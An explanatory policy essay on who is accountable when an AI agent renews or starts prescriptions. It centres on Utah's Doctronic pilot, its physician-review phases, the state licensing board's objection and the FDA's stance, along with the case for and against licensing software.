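# Who is accountable when an AI agent performs a licensed clinical role

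## Clinical licenses, delegation and three kinds of accountability

In the United States, a person needs a state license to diagnose illness, prescribe drugs or dispense them. A licensing board, usually made up mostly of members of the profession, can restrict or revoke that license. A clinical AI agent is software that carries out a clinical task for a particular patient, such as issuing a prescription, rather than only advising a clinician. Utah has let an AI agent renew prescriptions since January 2026 and, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), has since opened a path for AI to start acne treatment, with doctors reviewing every case. If an agent's mistake harms a patient, it is hard to say who should be held accountable, because most existing rules are based on the assumption that a licensed human made the decision.

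### What a license allows

A clinician's scope of practice is the set of clinical acts that their license allows them to perform. Physicians have the widest scope. The Utah Code, for instance, counts diagnosing, treating and prescribing for any human disease or injury as the practice of medicine. A registered nurse assesses patients, gives drugs that someone else has ordered and watches for changes, but ordinarily cannot prescribe. A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with graduate training who can also diagnose and prescribe. Some states give nurse practitioners full practice authority, which lets them do all this without a physician's supervision. Others require a physician to supervise or to sign a collaboration agreement. Pharmacists dispense drugs, check doses and look for dangerous combinations, and they can refuse to fill a prescription that looks wrong. Many states also let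 pharmacists prescribe a few things, such as vaccines or contraceptives. All of this varies by state, so an act that is legal for a nurse practitioner in one state can be illegal in another.

Federal law relies on these state licenses to regulate prescription drugs. In the U.S. Code, *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* allows a pharmacy to dispense such a drug only if a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug" has prescribed it or authorized a refill.

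A prescription refill is different from a renewal. If a doctor prescribes a month of tablets with three refills, the pharmacist can hand over the next three bottles without anyone making a new decision about treatment. Once those run out, someone with the authority to prescribe has to decide whether the patient should stay on the drug, and that new authorization is a renewal. News reports about Utah often call both refills, but the agent there issues renewals.

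Clinicians delegate some of their work, which means they hand a clinical task to someone else while keeping some responsibility for how it is done. The 2006 text of the Utah Code, for example, describes a medical assistant as an "unlicensed individual" who does specific tasks that a physician assigns, under that physician's "direct and immediate supervision". The assistant can work without a license because a licensed physician chose the task and is close enough to step in. Like the assistant, an AI agent has no license and a limited job, but it is not an individual, and there may be no physician nearby when it acts.

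### Advising, acting after approval, acting first

How far a clinician's license still covers what the software does depends a good deal on whether a clinician decides before the software acts. Some AI tools only advise. For example, the software warns that two drugs interact, and the clinician decides what to do. Other systems act after approval, preparing a prescription renewal and sending it once a clinician has signed. An agent that acts first sends the prescription to the pharmacy on its own. A clinician may review it afterwards, review a sample that happens to include it, or never see it.

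The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, used a slightly finer scale in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. The scale has four degrees of activity: non-directive, action directing, action taking with a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Non-directive and action-directing software both count as advising. A score for the risk of heart disease is non-directive, while a message telling a patient to go to the emergency room directs action. The FDA combines this scale with a second one, which rates how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. In the agency's examples, software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own (Innolitics, 2026, *FDA Releases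 Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*).

The boundaries between these degrees are not sharp. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA treats the difference between informing and directing as a possible continuum, and that a chatbot can start with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues. A physician's approval can also be nominal, as when the physician signs renewals without reading them. An agent can move from one degree to another without any change to its code if the company stops asking a doctor to sign.

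Few prescribers in a recent survey supported letting AI prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians with prescribing authority, three-quarters of them physicians. For refills of low-risk drugs to patients without complex conditions, 23.5% supported it. Support was 14% for medically complex patients, and 5% or less for any new prescription or a refill of a high-risk drug. The researchers recruited through institutional email lists, so the exact percentages may not hold for prescribers at large. But opposition exceeded 83% for new prescriptions and high-risk refills, so a more representative sample would be very unlikely to show majority support for either.

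### Discipline, supervision and liability

People who ask who is accountable for a medical error may be asking who can lose permission to practice, who had to watch and intervene, or who compensates the patient. These three questions often have different answers.

Licensing boards handle professional discipline. After a complaint, the board investigates and can reprimand a clinician, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the license. Discipline is meant to protect future patients, and it does not compensate the injured patient. The board can also act when no one has been injured. For example, it can suspend a surgeon who turns up drunk even if the operation goes well. A board can generally discipline only the people it licenses.

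A supervisor's duty begins before anything goes wrong. It can come from a statute, a contract or a hospital's policy, and it requires the supervisor to notice trouble and step in. That takes time, information and the power to stop what is happening, and a person formally named as supervisor may have none of these.

Courts decide liability. In an ordinary malpractice suit, the patient has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured her as a result. The standard of care is the conduct a court expects of a reasonably careful practitioner in the same role, and it is usually established by testimony from other members of the profession. Under the law of liability for delegated care, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer made no error.

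If a hospital nurse gives a patient ten times the ordered dose of insulin, the nursing board can discipline the nurse. The charge nurse had a duty to oversee the shift, but she may face neither discipline nor a judgment if she could not reasonably have caught the error. The hospital or its insurer will probably pay any damages. These three parties are connected because the hospital employs the nurse and chose her supervisor. The nurse who made the error also has a license to lose. If an AI agent made the same error, the hospital might still pay and the charge nurse might still have a duty to watch, but the board would have nobody to discipline for the error itself.

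LaRocco and colleagues gave clinicians several scenarios in which an AI prescription had gone wrong and asked them to rate the responsibility of the physician, the patient, the health system, the regulator and the AI company from 0 to 5. The clinicians spread responsibility across these parties, but assigned more to the organizations than to the individuals. They accepted more responsibility for the physician when the agent had escalated the case and the physician had agreed with the agent. A single scale cannot show whether a respondent thought the company should pay, should have been monitoring the agent, or both. As clinicians, the respondents also have an interest in how responsibility is assigned.

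### Products and practice

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical products, including software that performs a medical function, while the states regulate medical practice, meaning who may treat patients and how. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* explains that the FDA's authority over products rests on Congress's power over interstate commerce. States license professions under their general power to protect public health and safety. Under *Practice of medicine* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, federal law on drugs and devices does not limit a practitioner's authority to prescribe a legally marketed device to a patient for any condition. For example, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a pacemaker, and a doctor decides which patients get one. State boards and courts handle cases where the doctor chooses badly.

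This works well enough as long as the product and the practitioner are separate. An agent that prescribes is a product doing a practitioner's job, so it arguably falls under both regimes.

Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from device regulation. According to Arnold & Porter's summary of guidance updated in January 2026, the FDA considers whether the software is meant to support a professional's judgment rather than replace or direct it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. If an agent renews a prescription before any clinician has looked at it, there is no professional judgment for the agent to support. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) concludes that such an agent is a device under the FDA's own guidance. Prescribing also falls clearly within Utah's definition of practicing medicine,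 and the federal drug statute requires a licensed practitioner. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that most state practice acts are written on the assumption that this practitioner is human.

Executives of Doctronic, the company whose agent renews prescriptions in Utah, place it on the practice side, under the state, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July. The FDA has not contested this. It planned a hands-off approach to AI prescribing tools for the time being, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, and a spokesperson said that the agency had authorized no AI chatbots. (Innolitics, a consulting firm, describes a near neighbor: UpDoc, a narrow language-model device that works under a clinician's supervision and that the FDA cleared in December 2025.)

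The FDA states on its page for the August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal authority. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA expects some agentic systems to be devices and others not, but does not specify how to distinguish them, and that formal policy could be months or years away. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that comments closed in October and that the agency received hundreds of them.

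H.R. 238, a bill in Congress, would let AI qualify as a prescriber only if both the state authorized it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The bill had not left committee as of April 2026, according to Bressman.

The split affects accountability because each level has powers the other lacks. The FDA can demand evidence before a product is sold and act against a defective one, while a medical board can suspend a doctor. If each treats the agent as the other's responsibility, neither will use its powers.

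### The renewal case

In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and spironolactone for heart failure. Doctors often prescribe the two drugs together, but both make the body retain potassium, which can stop the heart at high levels. Clinicians therefore order blood tests for potassium and kidney function when a patient starts the combination and at intervals afterwards, with extra care for older patients and those with weak kidneys.

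Her refills run out, and instead of waiting for an appointment, she visits the website of a company whose AI agent renews prescriptions. The agent confirms her identity, finds both prescriptions in a pharmacy database and asks about her medical history, much as ABC News described the process in Utah. She reports no problems, unaware that her kidneys have deteriorated since her last blood test, fourteen months ago. The agent has no laboratory results, does not ask for any, and renews both drugs for ninety days. Her pharmacist fills the prescriptions. A physician under contract to the company reviews a sample of renewals each week, but hers is not in the sample. Three weeks later she arrives at an emergency room with weak muscles and a slow pulse, and the hospital admits her with dangerously high potassium. A blood test on the day of the renewal would have revealed the danger.

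Five parties were involved: the developer, which built the agent; the deployer, which offers the agent's service to patients; the reviewing physician; the pharmacist; and the state that allowed the service to operate. The developer and deployer may be the same company, but here they are separate.

| Party | Discipline: a license to lose? | Supervision: what could it have watched? | Liability: might it pay? |
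|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No clinical license | How the agent performs across all patients | Possibly, for a defective product |
| Deployer | No clinical license, though the state could end its permission to operate | Which records the agent can see, and how many cases a physician reviews | Possibly, for its own failures or those of its staff |
| Reviewing physician | Yes | The renewals in the sample | Possibly, if the review fell below the standard of care |
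| Pharmacist | Yes | Both prescriptions, before dispensing | Possibly, if a careful pharmacist would have called someone |
| State | No | The terms of the service and its record | Rarely, since states are immune from many lawsuits |

The pharmacist's accountability is less certain than the table suggests. Quarles asks how a pharmacist's "corresponding responsibility" applies when an AI made the renewal decision. That phrase comes from federal rules on controlled substances, and neither lisinopril nor spironolactone is one, but pharmacists generally have to screen ordinary prescriptions for dangerous combinations too. This pair would probably trigger a warning on the pharmacy's screen. But the combination is common and often correct, and the pharmacist may have no more access to the patient's blood tests than the agent had.

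If the physician had to approve every renewal before it went out, and approved this one without asking for a blood test, the harm would be the same. But a licensed person would have made the final decision, so the medical board and the patient's lawyer would both have an obvious person to investigate first. In the original version, the only two people with licenses at stake are a physician who never saw the case and a pharmacist who received what looked like a routine prescription. The developer and the deployer chose to let the agent renew these drugs without a recent blood test, and neither has a clinical license.

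## Utah's trials of AI agents that renew and start prescriptions

The company in the renewal case resembles Doctronic, which provides Utah's renewal agent, runs a free medical chatbot, and sells video visits with physicians. The Utah Department of Commerce called Utah's renewal program the country's first state-approved program to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

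The program operates under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract in which the state relaxes its rules for one company's monitored trial. The Utah Code allows such an agreement where an existing law or rule might hinder an AI product. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates the terms, but the agency that regulates the field, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign. The Office published the contract as a *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although all three parties had signed it in October 2025. It runs for twelve months, and either the Office or Doctronic can end it at any time for any reason.

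### What the state agreed not to enforce

Under the agreement, the Division promises not to treat the agent's renewals as unlawful practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, but it does not give the agent a license. The agent must meet most of a telehealth provider's duties, but it does not have to create a medical record and make it available to the patient.

A second promise protects physicians. Every prescription from the agent carries a licensed physician's name, and the Division will not charge a clinician with unprofessional conduct if the clinician's only role is to be that named prescriber and they have no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is hard to reconcile with the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, where the Office writes that named professionals are responsible for what the tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". If the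 agent issues a renewal by itself and the physician is only the named prescriber, the signed text appears to shield the physician from discipline. The promise probably does not cover a physician who reviews a case carelessly and approves it, because that physician has done more than serve as the named prescriber.

Neither promise affects lawsuits. Under the agreement, an injured patient keeps every legal remedy. Doctronic, which is both developer and deployer, is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service and agrees to protect the Office and the Division from any claims that result.

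But Doctronic's own terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, according to the Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6. The Office reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice suits. It proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. According to the Office's FAQ, participating companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms.

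The FAQ also requires companies either to carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or to self-insure. The October 2025 text contains no such requirement. A self-insured company pays claims from its own funds, so a badly injured patient's compensation would depend on a young company having enough money.

### How the agent handles a request

A patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the name matches. The system then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

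Next the agent takes a medical history, asking what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has new side effects, allergies, diagnoses or medications. The protocol also covers whether the patient has completed "appropriate surveillance laboratory tests". If everything falls within the guidelines, the agent recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. It must escalate complex or conflicting cases to a physician. The patient can ask for a human at any point, and the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system, can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

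The agent cannot start a drug or change a dose. The signed list has 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and blood thinners. It excludes all controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injectables. The Office has since cut the list to 190 by removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and a headache remedy containing the sedative butalbital.

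Lisinopril and spironolactone, the two drugs in the renewal case, are both on the signed list. Patients on spironolactone need regular blood tests, so the Office was incorrect when it wrote in its May memorandum that the list excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". The Office went on to propose blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the same list. Doctronic's protocol would require the agent to ask the 68-year-old about her blood tests, but not to see the results. She might honestly answer that she had been tested and nobody had called about a problem.

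### Three phases of physician review

In the first phase, which the agreement set to cover the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second phase, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the agent sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third phase, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published by Fierce Healthcare, says physicians review a 10% sample in the second phase, which does not match the signed agreement.

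The Office has since tightened the requirements for leaving the first phase. According to its FAQ, the whole pilot could previously advance after physicians had reviewed 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medications needs 250 reviews of its own and the Office's approval. The signed list sorts drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If those classes are the groups, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list could advance.

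The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no thresholds the agent must meet. Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion Health, does set thresholds. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's agent, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

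Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one, the latest phase on record, when Fierce Healthcare reported on it around August 2026, seven months after launch. The original twelve months ended in October. The Office's FAQ states that the Office would have to decide on any continuation, but reports no decision. So the published record describes an agent that acts only after a physician approves, although the state and the company have both called it autonomous.

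### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewing 72% of requests and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually approved the renewal. In total, at least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

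The 97% figure is the less informative of the two. As Fierce Healthcare describes the process, the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Measuring how often the first physician approved too readily would require a second review of some approvals as well. The second opinions show that physicians often disagree about renewals, so a reviewer's doubt does not always mean that the agent was wrong. Even so, Doctronic's agent would miss Legion's 98% threshold by either figure.

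Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Since 250 prescriptions would have been enough to leave phase one under the old rule, the total was probably in the hundreds at most. If the agent had recommended 200 renewals, for example, the remaining 3% would be six patients. A few hundred reviews are too few to estimate reliably how often a rare but serious error occurs.

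The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which needs good agreement rates to move to the next phase. They also saw the agent's recommendation, which may have made them more likely to agree than a physician deciding without it. A more basic limit is that they judged renewals using the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to find out that a patient's kidneys had deteriorated, a reviewer could agree in good faith, and the case would count as a success. Some reviewers asked for laboratory results, which is the right response in the renewal case. According to the published figures, a second physician overruled about two-thirds of all requests for more information.

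Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The Office, however, wrote in the data sheet that overcaution was "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. A wrong renewal can put a patient in the hospital, whereas an unnecessary escalation takes up some of her time. If Doctronic does loosen the system, the phase-one figures will apply to an earlier version. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned in JAMA Health Forum that once a state has accepted a tool, the vendor may change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again.

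About three months into the pilot, the Office stated on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to it. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between the agent and its physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside red team, which deliberately tried to make the agent misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops would prevent the agent from authorizing controlled substances. These findings give some reassurance about patients who answer honestly, but less about people who lie to the agent to get a drug.

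The Office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. It had anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support for several languages, but had left most outcome measures for later phases. The main argument for the program is that patients often stop taking drugs they need. In its May memorandum, the Office cited an estimate that this is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. The pilot would still have to measure whether patients who use the agent take their drugs more reliably, because neither figure is evidence of this.

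At first there were no plans for independent evaluation, according to a Stanford summary, published in March, of the JAMA Health Forum commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Office later started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, lists third-party validation of the company's reported data among the Office's improvements to the pilot. It also lists Mello as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group.

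### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on physicians' licenses, learned about the agreement only after the service had gone live. In a letter of April 20, signed by eleven of its fourteen members, the Board recommended suspending the program immediately, pending further discussion. It argued that every renewal calls for clinical reassessment, in which the prescriber has to consider side effects, interactions, the dose and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

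The state refused the next day. The heads of the Office and the Division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care, because several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a physician was approving every renewal. They also noted that the Board serves "in an advisory capacity" and suggested that its members had bypassed the state's open-meetings law by writing a letter outside a public meeting.

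The reply is persuasive about phase one, which is close to a doctor signing renewals that an assistant has prepared. It is weaker on the later phases, when the agent would send renewals without prior approval. For those, the officials relied on the evidence that phase one would produce, and so far that evidence is mostly judgments by Doctronic's own physicians.

Much of the disagreement is about whether renewing a prescription is a clinical decision or an administrative task. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic referred to "repetitive administrative tasks" and said that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) sided with the Board in a May letter, arguing that laboratory work may be overdue or the patient's condition may have changed. Each description is accurate for some renewals. A stable patient on an allergy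 tablet needs very little reassessment, but the woman in the renewal case needed a blood test. To distinguish between these kinds of renewal, the agent needs information that the patient may not have.

The Office took up that problem in its May memorandum. A health record may contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes that a doctor has stopped a drug. Surescripts shows mainly what pharmacies have dispensed. The Office considered three options:

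- Require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's record, or to hold a free telehealth appointment, before the agent renews anything.
- Require Doctronic to recommend one or the other by the second visit, and to record the reason if the patient declines.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

It chose the middle option, mainly to protect access. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut out the people the pilot was supposed to help. It also pointed out that pharmacists and doctors already handle some refills with little information. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization, and doctors covering for a colleague often clear a queue of requests without examining each one closely.

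The Office acknowledged that the comparison with pharmacists has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. The Office also conceded that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic's agent handles. It concluded that the drug list had already removed most of the danger, but this is the weak point in the argument, given the drugs on it.

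The Office proposed stricter rules for several riskier drugs. For example, patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The Office proposed nothing similar for lisinopril or spironolactone. So in the renewal case, Doctronic would have had to suggest retrieving the woman's record, which would probably have shown that her last test was fourteen months old. If she had declined, the agent could still have gone ahead with the renewal.

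The Board did not get the suspension it wanted, but its members formed an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office and now receives new medical proposals before they are approved. The Office's FAQ describes the Board as "well placed to tell us where a pilot's oversight is thin". The group can comment and press for changes, but the Office and the Division still decide.

### The FDA's response

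Utah can waive only its own rules, so the agreement leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. The FDA has taken a hands-off approach, as the Associated Press also reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but that is not the same as giving permission.

The agency has not reviewed evidence and found the agent safe, and it could change its position without any change in the law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised federal legal questions about a newer pilot in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Those questions, including whether only a licensed human may prescribe, remain open for Doctronic too.

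The Office answers that question by pointing to the physician named on each prescription. It says in its FAQ that a licensed physician approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". In phase one, physicians approve each refill directly. In later phases, they would approve refills through a protocol written in advance, and it is not obvious that this amounts to a prescription by a licensed practitioner, as the federal drug statute requires. The prescription's validity would also depend on the physician's license, while the state promised not to discipline a physician who did nothing but supply that license.

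### New pilots in October 2026

Legion's pilot was narrower than Doctronic's. Its agent renews prescriptions for maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, but not for antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and must hand the patient over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy.

In October Utah approved a pilot in which an AI agent starts treatment rather than only renewing prescriptions. Nolla Health's app can diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams and other topical drugs. The agent uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. It cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Nolla claims that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations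 in real cases.

| Pilot | What the agent may do | Physician reviews before issue | Physician reviews afterwards | Sampling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample, monthly |
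| Nolla Health | Start and refill topical acne drugs | First 100 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews | Sample, weekly |

Nolla's agent makes a diagnosis, whereas the renewal agents start from one a clinician has already made. Yet Nolla's agent can begin acting on its own after fewer patients. The likely justification is that its mistakes do less damage. If a cream irritates the skin, the patient can stop using it. The agent could still mistake another skin condition for acne. The pilot runs until October 5, 2027.

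Utah approved two more pilots at about the same time. August AI, a health companion app, will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Neither had begun by October 8, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. All three new pilots could eventually deliver care without a human reviewing it first, as Vaidya (2026) noted in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

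*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's program. The Office has also added evaluators from outside the state government, who will examine the clinical and technical side of each new proposal, in addition to the clinicians and the Board's working group. In its slides for the Board, the Office asked for help with about 40 new proposals.

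## What a professional license does, and whether software can hold one

Utah lets Doctronic's agent work without a license, under a contract the state can cancel at will. Some policymakers want to go further and license such agents, while other states have passed laws that reserve clinical roles for people. Both positions depend on what a license does when a person holds one.

### The jobs of a license

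To get a license to practice, a physician has to graduate from an accredited school, train under supervision and pass a series of exams, so even a patient who knows nothing about medicine can assume some minimum of skill. A license also identifies who acted, so an investigator can trace a wrong prescription to one named person with a record.

Licensing laws restrict both what people without a license may do and what they may call themselves. Someone without a license may not prescribe lisinopril, and may not call himself a physician even if he only gives advice. A website could therefore break the law by renewing prescriptions on its own. Even a website that offers only conversation could break it by introducing its chatbot as a doctor.

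Finally, the board can suspend or revoke a license. In the renewal case, though, suspending the reviewing physician's license would not change how the agent handles the next request.

### Dent v. West Virginia and the Flexner Report

In the first half of the nineteenth century, many American states repealed their medical licensing laws, partly because of the egalitarian politics of the time, while new medical colleges opened quickly and set their own standards, according to the Neal Museum's *James Reeves and the Professionalization of Medicine* (2024). Some states, including West Virginia, later regulated medicine again. West Virginia's 1882 statute required anyone practicing medicine to hold a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, to have practiced continuously in the state for ten years, or to pass an examination by the Board of Health.

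A physician named Dent had practiced for six years and had a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati. The Board decided the college was not reputable. Dent kept practicing, and a court fined him $50. He argued that the state had taken away his livelihood without due process of law.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Dent in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), which is still the basic authority for medical licensing. Justice Field reasoned that anyone may need a physician but "comparatively few can judge" a physician's learning and skill, so patients have to rely on the license. The requirements must relate to the profession, and a person must be able to meet them through "reasonable study or application". States may add conditions as medicine advances.

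Field's reasoning about patients applies just as well to an AI agent, since a patient cannot judge its skill either. His limits on the state are harder to apply because they protect a citizen's right to follow a lawful profession, which software does not have. Under *Dent*, a state could probably refuse to license any AI agent, though a company could try other constitutional arguments.

Licensing became much stricter in the following decades. In 1910 Abraham Flexner, an educator working for the Carnegie Foundation, published a report on all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. He found many without proper laboratories or access to hospital patients, and recommended closing most of them. Some weak schools had already begun to close or merge, and state boards sped this up by refusing to license graduates of substandard schools. The surviving schools taught more science and admitted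 better-prepared students, but they trained fewer doctors, and five of the seven Black medical schools closed. Stricter requirements protect the patients who get care but can leave others without any. Utah faced the same trade-off when it decided not to require full medical records.

### How well boards discipline physicians

Boards depend heavily on complaints and close most of them without disciplining anyone. Many complaints have no merit, so this alone does not show that boards are lenient. A better test is how boards respond when a hospital has already found a problem. In 2011, Public Citizen examined a federal register of actions against physicians and found that more than half of the physicians whose hospital privileges had been restricted or revoked had faced no action from any state board. Some of the hospital actions may have been too minor to justify board discipline, but they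 were serious enough for the hospital to report. Rates of serious discipline also differ several-fold between states, more than differences in physician quality could plausibly explain.

Boards also deal with many problems that software would not have. They discipline physicians for drinking at work, sexual misconduct and selling prescriptions, as well as for poor care. Maxine Papadakis and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2005 that, compared with similar graduates, disciplined physicians had about three times the odds of a record of unprofessional behavior in medical school. A board that regulated AI agents would need different expertise, because it would spend much less time on misconduct and much more on test results, software changes and missing data.

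### Companies and the practice of medicine

Many states bar companies from practicing medicine, even through licensed physicians they employ. This rule, called the corporate practice of medicine doctrine, comes from statutes, court decisions and opinions of state attorneys general. Courts reasoned that a license requires learning, skill and good character, which only an individual can have. They also worried that a manager who controls a doctor's pay might put profit ahead of patients. California, Texas and New York have fairly strict versions, while some other states barely enforce the rule. Most strict states make exceptions, such as for some hospitals and physician-owned professional corporations.

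Investors commonly work around the doctrine by setting up two companies. Physicians own a medical practice, and a management company supplies its offices, software and billing for a fee. The physicians formally make every clinical decision, but the management company may have chosen the physician who owns the practice and may be able to replace her.

This arrangement is harder to defend when the software makes the decisions. A company can pressure a human doctor by shortening appointments or paying bonuses, but the doctor can still refuse. With an agent, the company can write the decision rule. In the renewal case, the developer and the deployer did not have to persuade any physician to skip the blood test. If the point of the doctrine is to keep lay owners out of clinical judgment, using an agent undermines it more than employing a physician does.

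The deployer could have a physician-owned practice adopt the agent, approve its protocol and decide how many cases to review. That might satisfy the doctrine against the corporate practice of medicine if the physicians could, in practice, change the protocol or switch the agent off. Licensing the agent would avoid the problem, but only by letting a company practice medicine through software. The company could then run a hundred thousand consultations a year with its agent, although it would still be forbidden to employ doctors.

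### The argument for licensing software

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent performs an act that the law reserves for license holders.
2. Whoever performs a reserved act needs a license.
3. A license can do its jobs when software holds it.

Whether an agent performs a reserved act depends on how much a clinician has already decided. UpDoc's device adjusts medication doses within limits set by the patient's own clinician, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). The device can reasonably be seen as carrying out the clinician's order, as an insulin pump does. In later phases, Doctronic's agent would decide whether a patient should stay on a drug before any Doctronic physician had looked at her case. That decision depends on facts about her that the physicians who approved the agent's protocol did not know.

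An AI agent does not necessarily need its own license to perform an act reserved for license holders. A medical assistant does some of a physician's work without a license because the physician remains responsible. A state could also treat the company as the practitioner. Or lawmakers could keep the act reserved for license holders and ban software from performing it, which is roughly how Illinois treats therapy. The case for licensing agents therefore depends mostly on whether a license would work.

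Exams modestly predict how well people will practice. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2007 that physicians with low patient-communication scores on Canada's national clinical skills exam later drew more complaints. But licensing boards rely on more than exams. A doctor who can answer a question about potassium has also spent years with patients and would probably notice if one looked ill, whereas a language model can give the same answer without that experience.

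On the other hand, a board could test software far more thoroughly than it can test a person. It could run the agent through thousands of simulated patients, including some who lie or forget, and repeat the test every month. But the board would have to test the whole service, including its connections to medical records. The agent in the renewal case might be right about when a patient taking spironolactone needs a blood test and still fail because nobody connected it to a laboratory database.

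Someone would also have to set the pass mark. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a conference whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

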